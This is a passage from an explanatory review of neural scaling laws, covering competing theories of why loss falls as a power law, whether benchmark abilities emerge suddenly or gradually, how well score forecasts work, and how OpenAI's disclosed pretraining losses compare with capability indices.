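The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 across six models in the Pythia family, which implies that the frequency of skills should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at at least 0.2. That fits the prediction, but it also fits any exponent between 0.04 and 0.44. This range includes both the 0.076 reported by Kaplan and colleagues and the 0.34 reported by Hoffmann and colleagues,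 so the test was very unlikely to contradict the prediction.

Another problem is the assumption that a model either has a skill or lacks it, which Michaud and colleagues call their riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This fits the explanation if most tokens depend on many skills, but many small jumps added together look just like smooth improvement. Michaud and colleagues also treat the skills as independent, though they acknowledge that some may depend on others.

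### Interference between features

The quantization model assumes a network has room for only a limited number of skills. Superposition lets a network exceed that limit but causes some interference. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the loss from this interference depends on the network's width, the number of dimensions in a layer.

Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model, like that of Elhage and colleagues, compresses a list of features into *m* dimensions and is trained to recover them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. The loss came from the features it dropped, and its exponent depended on how quickly the feature frequencies fell, much as in the quantization model. When they reversed the weight decay, so that it pushed the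 parameters to grow, the network represented all the features with overlapping directions. The loss was then proportional to 1/m, whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

The 1/m comes from geometry. For two random directions in *m* dimensions, the square of their overlap (how far one feature registers on the other) averages 1/m, because the squares of a direction's *m* coordinates add up to 1. A network can do slightly better than random by spreading its features evenly. With F features, the lowest possible average is

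$$\text{mean squared overlap} = \frac{F-m}{m\,(F-1)}$$

This is very close to 1/m as long as there are far more features than dimensions. The formula also implies that the law should end as the width approaches the number of features. With a million features, going from a width of 4,000 to 8,000 halves the interference almost exactly. Going from 500,000 to a million removes it, because every feature can then have a direction at right angles to all the others. The law can also fail if a handful of features account for nearly all use, because the network can then neglect the rest with little effect on the loss, which again depends on the feature frequencies.

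Current language models seem to be a long way from that end point. Their widths are in the thousands, and *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu, 2026) reports that the average overlap between the vectors for different tokens falls as models get wider, with no sign of levelling off. This suggests that models need far more features than they have dimensions, though Liu says the number of features can't be estimated.

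To test the law on real models, Liu and colleagues compared models of different widths within the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. Loss scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla results imply a similar exponent of about −0.86, because loss scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.34, and the number of parameters grew roughly as width to the power 2.52.

Both figures are a little below 1, and both come from models that got deeper as they got wider. Liu's later work separates the effects of width and depth. He argues that a language model's layers mostly make similar small corrections to the same estimate, so their errors average out and the part of the loss due to depth is proportional to 1 divided by the number of layers. A third part of the loss comes from unfinished training. Moving a probability closer to 1 requires an ever larger gap between the scores fed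 into softmax, while the adjustments made in training get smaller, so this part falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Liu fitted all three parts to the Chinchilla data, using the points that Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted, and got the following exponents.

| Part of the loss | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth | 1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
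| Training time, measured in tokens | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

If a model's width m and depth grow together, its parameter count N grows as m³. A loss proportional to 1/m is then proportional to N^(−1/3), an exponent very close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Liu reconciles this dependence on width with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a network's shape hardly matters. In Liu's account, the best ratio of width to depth is about 70, but any ratio from 30 to 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5 percent.

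The fit is good, but the toy model is very different from a language model. It has no transformer layers, and it just returns its input instead of predicting anything. To compare it with real models, Liu and colleagues had to treat each token as a feature, although language models also have features for many things besides tokens. They also say they did not study in detail why language models are in strong superposition.

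### Using text from further back

Both explanations so far are mainly about the size of the network. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* is about data, and it predicts the exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls toward its minimum as more of the preceding tokens are known. With *n* of them, the remaining gap is proportional to n^−γ. The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens *n* places apart, it is proportional to n^−β.

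A model can only learn to use a distant token if the training text is long enough for the correlation to stand out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2), so the furthest useful distance *n\** is where the two are equal:

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = D^{-1/2} \;\Rightarrow\; n^* = D^{1/(2\beta)} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{excess loss} \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

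The last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within that distance well, so that most of the excess loss comes from what lies beyond it.

The researchers measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (value of more context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
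| β (weakening of correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent for data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Text needed to double the useful distance | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each collection. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates on both collections. For a harder test than matching a single slope, they also plotted the loss separately for each number of preceding tokens, n. These curves differ considerably, but they should coincide once the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss by n^−γ, and they mostly did. For up to 12 preceding tokens, the researchers also confirmed that models learn to use nearby text faster than the overall loss falls, as the derivation assumes.

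Neither constant is fitted to the curve that the theory predicts, so the theory has no free parameters in the usual sense. But the estimate of γ depends on trained models as well as the text. There are far too many possible contexts to count how often each one occurs, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Several architectures gave about the same value, which supports the estimate. On WikiText, the correlations weaken in two stages, and the researchers used only the first, which covers distances of up to about 32 tokens.

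The theory implies that more text lets a model relate words that are further apart. On TinyStories, ten times the text would extend the useful distance from 10 tokens to about 37. The useful distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences at most. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000, and nobody has shown that the same relation holds at that scale. The theory also doesn't cover the number of parameters or count concepts.

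### Power laws without skewed data

Many explanations of scaling laws trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) removed the power law from the data. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links, giving each point 13 neighbours on average. They then generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours, each with equal probability. In these sequences, all points are about equally common, correlations decay exponentially, and the only thing to learn is which points are neighbours.

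The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws had a squared error about 7 times lower than exponential curves for parameters and 24 times lower for data.

Ordinary statistics leads us to expect a power law in data for any fixed table of probabilities. If we count how often each point follows each other point and use the counts as predictions, the excess loss falls as 1/D, because the squared error of an estimated frequency shrinks at that rate as the sample grows. The transformers improved more slowly than plain counting does. There is no equally simple baseline for the number of parameters, but Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks may make good solutions easier for training to reach in a given number of steps.

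These results are hard to reconcile with the quantization model as a general explanation. If we treat each point's list of neighbours as a skill, all the skills are about equally common. The excess loss should then fall in a straight line as the network grows and reach zero when the last skill fits. Michaud and colleagues showed that skewed frequencies would be enough to produce a power law. Skewed frequencies may still be the cause in language, but they aren't necessary for a power law.

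The conflict with the theory based on language statistics is milder. In the random walk, only the current point helps to predict the next one, so a model can improve only by using that point better, not by looking further back. The loss falls with an exponent of 0.75, much faster than the 0.14 to 0.19 that the theory predicts for text. In language, a model also gains from looking further back, and that slower process would dominate. Interference between features could also contribute here, since it doesn't require skewed frequencies and the networks were all narrower than the number of points they had to represent. Barkeshli and colleagues mention superposition but leave the connection open.

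They then made the data gradually more like language, keeping the main training settings the same.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from counts of neighbouring token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
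| Web pages written by people | 0.50 | 0.41 |

So the structure of the data affects the exponents, even if it isn't needed for a power law to appear. The training settings affect them too. With the more usual way of setting the initial parameters and learning rates, longer contexts and larger batches, the parameter exponent for the web pages was only 0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the fits were sensitive to the range of sizes included, and that the random-graph results depended on a careful search for good learning rates. They suggest that the power law in parameters might disappear if one could train every small network as well as possible.

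### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | Effect of more parameters | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Adds skills, in proportion to N | Adds rarer skills, in proportion to D^0.75 if α is 0.34 |
| Superposition | Reduces interference between features that the model already represents | Not part of the toy model |
| Statistics of language | Not covered | Lets the model use relations between more distant words |
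| Random graph | Makes a fixed set of predictions more accurate | Makes the same predictions more accurate |

The biggest disagreement about concepts is between quantization and superposition. Liu compares features under quantization to bricks in a basket, which can hold only so many, and features under superposition to gases in a bottle, which can contain all of them at once. If superposition is right, a larger model has hardly any more concepts than a small one, and the number of possible combinations hardly grows either. That would count against the counting claim, but not necessarily against the claim that larger models are better at combining concepts. When *k* other features are active and their overlaps are roughly random, the squared interference on a feature averages about *k/m*, where *m* is the network's width, so a network twice as wide can have twice as many features active at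 the same level of interference.

In an intermediate case, where the frequencies are very uneven, Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network represents about m²/2 features well and the rest poorly. Since the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width m, the number of well-represented features would grow as N^(2/3). Ten times the parameters would give 4.6 times as many of these features and about 22 times as many pairs, so the counting claim would still hold.

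The exponents could in principle help decide between the quantization model and Liu's theory, but the fits differ from one another by more than the theories do. The quantization model requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, so a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25. Liu's theory puts both at one third. Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which is closer to quantization. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 and 0.37, which is closer to Liu. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same data separately for each model size, most of the data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6. They also found that the Pythia exponent of 0.083 nearly doubles if the fit includes a floor, which Michaud and colleagues had left out.

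Another disagreement is about whether the text or the network sets the exponent for data. In the theory based on language statistics, the text sets it, and TinyStories and WikiText did give different exponents with the same kind of network. Liu attributes it to softmax and the way networks learn confident predictions, which should give an exponent of one third for almost any text. Both could be right, because the experiments on the two collections restricted the amount of text, whereas Liu's law is about training time. The amount of text and training time are proportional only when a model sees each piece of text once. Liu also concludes that once a collection is large and varied enough, developers only need to train for longer. The experiments by Lovelace and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because further passes over a limited collection eventually made the model worse.

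If the text sets the exponents, a new architecture may lower the loss without changing how quickly it falls with more data, but if the network sets them, a better design could make the loss fall faster. In Liu's theory, the excess loss currently falls with compute C as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute. His most optimistic guess is that C^(−1/2) might be possible, which would reduce this to 4 times. That would require a network nobody has yet built, one whose layers build on each other's results instead of averaging out errors and which has a faster way to narrow down the vocabulary.

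## Does lower loss bring better benchmark scores, and does it do so gradually?

Lower loss usually brings better benchmark scores, but the same improvement in loss can greatly raise the score on one test and leave another unchanged. Some scores stay at the level of guessing through several increases in model size and then climb quickly. How researchers score the tests explains much, but probably not all, of this suddenness. Forecasts for single tests are still unreliable, but averages over many tests seem more regular.

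### From compute to loss to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often predict a model's score before training it, using two steps, as Meta did in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta first measured how the loss on a benchmark's correct answers fell with training compute in small models, and extended that trend to the compute planned for the large one. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted loss into accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

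The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the most a model can gain above that, *L₀* is the loss at which it has gained half of *a*, and *k* is the steepness. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) explains this shape. The curve is flat at high loss because weak models can only guess, and it flattens again at low loss because strong models can't score more than 100 percent.

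For a made-up test with four options per question, suppose *b* = 0.25, *a* = 0.75, *L₀* = 1.0 and *k* = 10. The loss falls by 0.1 in every row below.

| Fall in loss | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 1.40 | 25.5% | 26.3% | 0.8 points |
| 1.05 to 0.95 | 53.3% | 71.7% | 18.4 points |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.8 points |

The flat start of the curve makes forecasting hard. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves a score near 25 percent by about 1.4 points, so a developer with only weak models couldn't detect the gain in the top row, let alone predict where the curve will turn upwards. Meta's researchers therefore included the older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small models, when they fitted the S-curve. The model-ladder method came within 3 percent of the true score on four benchmarks, including MMLU,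 a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Its errors were larger on three others, including two sets of school science questions.

Even a lower loss on the correct answer may not raise a multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on the probability the model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.25, and spreads the rest over other text. A larger model has learned what answers to such questions look like, so it gives the same two answers 0.30 and 0.35. Its loss on the correct answer is 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it still picks the wrong one. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that scoring only the top choice is one reason the abilities of leading models have been so hard to predict.

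Many researchers start from the ordinary training loss instead, which is easier to obtain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests in the two languages. On each test, models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

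The match between loss and ability holds only as long as the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, with the text fixed, it holds across changes of architecture and even of tokenizer.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then did far better at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored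 well above it.

A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow may still rise at a larger scale. In the Word in Context test, models decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later scored above chance without a redesign of that kind.

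Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears could change. For example, they expected better training text to lower it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has *k* parts, such as the digits of a sum, and an answer counts only if every part is correct. If a model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p^k*, the same formula as in the chaining claim. With ten parts, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 35 to 90 percent. A 1 percent increase in *p* raises the success rate by about *k* percent of its value.

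To connect this with scaling laws, let ℓ be the loss on each part. Since ℓ = −ln *p*, the success rate can also be written as e^(−kℓ). If ℓ follows a power law with no floor, it halves every time the model grows by some fixed factor. Each row of the table below represents a model larger than the one in the previous row by that factor.

| Loss per part | Chance of getting a part right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
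|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 9.8 | 78% |

By the time complete answers become common, the model has made most of its progress on the parts. Steady improvement in separate skills can produce a steep rise in a score even if the skills don't help each other, so a steep rise is no evidence that concepts compound.

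Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are not really independent, but the formula matched the behaviour of GPT-3 models fairly well. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump for answers of four or five digits when they counted only exact answers, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need changing.

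They also wrote more test questions, because a small test can fail to detect a low success rate. The model in the top row of the table would get one question in about 3,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test of several hundred. On the larger tests, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. The comparison was also limited because only four sizes of GPT-3 were available. The two largest had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise between them could look abrupt.

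For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 percent of the jumps that an earlier researcher had identified there occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other, for multiple-choice questions, gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the multiple-choice rule that disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sufficiently harsh scoring rule.

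The all-or-nothing score is still valid, since a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong and, for most purposes, useless. The smoother score is valuable mainly because it's easier to extrapolate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, leaves open whether an ability that looks sudden under one score and gradual under another should count as emergent.

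### Jumps that the scoring doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat, which agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long chain of parts that must all be right. And *p^k* describes how the whole answer changes as the parts improve, but doesn't explain why the parts improve when they do.

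Multiple-choice scoring turns gradual progress on each question into a jump, which happens when the correct option becomes the model's top choice. The average over thousands of questions will still rise gradually if these jumps happen at different model sizes. It would jump only if many questions did so at about the same model size, and the scoring rule gives no reason to expect that.

The experiments by Du and colleagues are the best evidence here that the scoring method is not the only cause of sudden improvements. On eight of their 12 tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school maths problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues also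 measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but a model can improve it without learning any answers. With four options, a model that gives one random option a probability of 1 averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can thus halve its score just by becoming less sure of its guesses. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smoothly improving Brier score like LaMDA's is therefore not enough to show that a model was gradually learning the task.

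Du and colleagues found that scores on the four tests stayed flat until loss fell to 2.2, then climbed gradually. Nobody could have predicted the climb from the flat part of the curve. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests improve later because they are harder. Question format doesn't seem to be the reason, since a reading test with a format much like MMLU's improved from the start. The maths problems take several steps to solve, so the low chance of getting every step right, *p^k*, could account for part of their late start. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it can't be applied to other models.

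*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small networks, based on continuous measurements of the models' internals instead of task scores. If that result holds in larger models, better scoring rules won't remove every jump.

### How good are the forecasts?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see whether the score on each task follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, the scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Tasks with a sharp rise fitted an S-curve better than a line, so the 39 percent figure somewhat understates how well the two-step method works.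 But knowing that a task follows an S-curve doesn't help a developer much if they have seen only the flat part.

Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. The models and their scores stayed the same, but the RedPajama models scored better at a given loss on C4, while the C4 models scored better at a given loss on program code.

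Other irregularities came from the experiments. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one team's results but improved steadily in another's, where the questions had a different number of options. One study found no trend on a test of yes-or-no questions because its models' losses were too close together. Lourie and colleagues left out one test because the software's answer key had been wrong. They expect that better methods may make the forecasts more reliable.

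In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores instead of looking for the right formula. The network learned from 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 text collections, with scores on 66 tasks. It predicts the scores for the last 80 percent of a new run from the scores in the first 20 percent and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of other text.

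The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss. The logistic curves' errors therefore came only from predicting the score from the loss. The table shows the average errors on four of the tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Always predicting the average score | Logistic curve | Neural network |
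|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing an everyday scene) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, predicting scores from the exact future loss was hardly better than predicting the average score from the training runs. About 90 percent of the network's advantage over logistic curves came from using a flexible model and the earlier scores, and only 10 percent came from the probabilities of individual tokens. Adding the average loss gave no benefit. So at least for these models, a test's past scores predicted its future scores better than the loss did.

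The network also did better than logistic curves on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its training. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves. But it needs scores from the start of the run it is forecasting, which a developer deciding whether to train a much larger model doesn't have yet.

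Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, and can change its scores a great deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high post-trained models can score for a given amount of pretraining compute, without using loss. They used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, meant to lie above 98 percent of the models' scores. They then checked whether the curve also lay above 98 percent of the scores of models from the following few months.

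On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the target. The estimates for 10²⁴ operations include 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54 percent on difficult competition mathematics. But the mathematics curve kept moving upwards, so forecasts from older models were too low.

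The stability on the four benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only at amounts of compute that both included, so they tested whether the curves hold over time but not whether they extend to larger models. The S-curve missed the target share by 2.2 percentage points on average, but a flat line that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6, so this measure left the S-curve little room to do better.

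Scores also rose a lot at a fixed model size. They estimated that the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose over the period from 3 to 94 percent on the mathematics test and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Base models without post-training came close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but were far behind in mathematics. Post-training therefore probably accounts for much of the gain in mathematics, while the knowledge needed for MMLU-Pro still depends more on size.

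### Do scaling laws describe abilities at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think people misread scaling laws. The laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care much more about what the model can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no law that governs when new abilities appear. Larger models have brought new abilities so far, but the two writers think the loss curves give no reason to expect this to continue. They lean towards the view that models mostly learn tasks represented in their training text, in which case more text will eventually stop helping.

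They concede that new abilities would be predictable if researchers could find a measure that changes smoothly. But they think such a measure is hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. To use the *p^k* formula, for example, one has to know what the parts of a task are, measure each of them, and assume that a model that can do the parts can also put them together.

Researchers usually reply that averages over many tasks are more regular than scores on single tasks. Hu and colleagues treat this as established, and Gadre and colleagues, who supplied the 46 tasks above, fitted a power law between perplexity and the average error over many tasks. One reason to expect this regularity is that random errors partly cancel. If each of 46 scores is off by about 4 points independently, their average is off by only about 0.6. Another is that tests start improving at different losses.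 If ten tests follow the S-curve from the start of this section, with midpoints at losses of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0, their average rises by a steady 3.8 points for every 0.1 drop in loss over most of that range, even though each test does most of its rising in a short stretch. In the same way, the sudden improvements on Michaud and colleagues' 500 subtasks added up to a smooth loss curve.

The second reason doesn't hold if scores on many tests start to rise at the same loss, as they did at 2.2 on Du and colleagues' four tests. There is still some evidence of a common trend. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained about 95 percent of the variation in scores on their six benchmarks, and only one clearly rose with compute.

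So Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic if they mean that scores follow no regular pattern. Their pessimism is better justified for particular abilities, because a smooth average over 50 tests doesn't show which scores will improve next and contains no information about a task that nobody has turned into a test.

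## Has the ability of frontier models followed their loss?

The ability of frontier models has only partly followed their loss. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly on benchmarks while the loss of its base models, the networks before any post-training, hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but benchmark results kept rising at roughly the same rate. The losses come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published figures that leading developers normally keep secret. He argues that loss is a key measure of progress in AI, and that developers should agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

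### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI measured the losses on its own program code. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Private code is useful because a model that has memorised its test looks better than it is. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes members of the team that built that model, who call the codebase their best test text and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

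Pachocki's text gives only some of the values. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft has since added one by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission. The third column below is *e* raised to minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

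| Model | Loss | Average probability of the actual next token | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful written reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

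Pachocki's chart has more points. As Mowshowitz reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3. By GPT-6.2 it was far below that of GPT-5.2, and it is lower still for a model that OpenAI has so far used only internally.

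The abilities in the last column were described after they were observed. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those losses. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, so it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

### Ability rose while the loss stood still

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so it can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The middle four values below come from Epoch's page on the index's trend. The first and last come from two other Epoch pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Scores differ by a few tenths of a point between Epoch's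 editions of the index.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 7 points a year between GPT-4 and o1-mini, and by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5. The faster rise began with o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch found that models without written reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The loss hardly changed in this period, so post-training and written reasoning must account for most of the gain.

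Pachocki's explanation is that pretraining gives a model latent abilities, which developers then bring out through post-training and prompting. GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it.

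This is plausible but hard to refute, because any improvement without a change in loss can count as bringing out an ability the model already had. A better test would be to give the same post-training to several base models with different losses and compare the results. Pachocki's post doesn't include such a test.

The index also shows little sign that the steep fall in loss made ability grow faster. The index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, hardly more than before. Perhaps the gains from reasoning were shrinking by then and better pretraining made up the difference. The index may also be too crude to show a speedup. Its scale has no natural unit, so 10 points at the top may not represent the same increase in ability as 10 points at the bottom.

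GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the last points on Pachocki's chart, shows how uneven ability can be at a low loss. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. But Mowshowitz says in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most users reacted negatively. The model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants.

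### What OpenAI has not disclosed

We can't place these losses on a scaling law because OpenAI hasn't published the models' parameter counts, training tokens or compute. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says that model size alone explains much of the variation in performance among the company's current models. He ranks four of them by size, from Luna through Terra and Sol to Astra, but gives no parameter counts.

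Outside estimates can sometimes show which of two models used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. This broke the usual pattern, in which each new GPT model used more compute than the last and improved as a result.

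The reason seems to have been a shortage of hardware. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies had to divide their chips between pretraining, post-training and running the models. They didn't have enough to expand pretraining while also doing the experiments that make new models more efficient, and they lacked enough chips in one place for a very large training run. The flat stretch in OpenAI's losses therefore doesn't mean that larger models had stopped improving. GPT-4.5 was larger and had a lower loss, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its products.

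The causes of the fall in loss in 2026 are less clear. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. A better training method and a larger budget can produce the same loss, but the next improvement will cost very different amounts depending on which one did. Raschka would like the losses plotted against training compute instead of the date, which would show how much of the fall came from spending more on compute.

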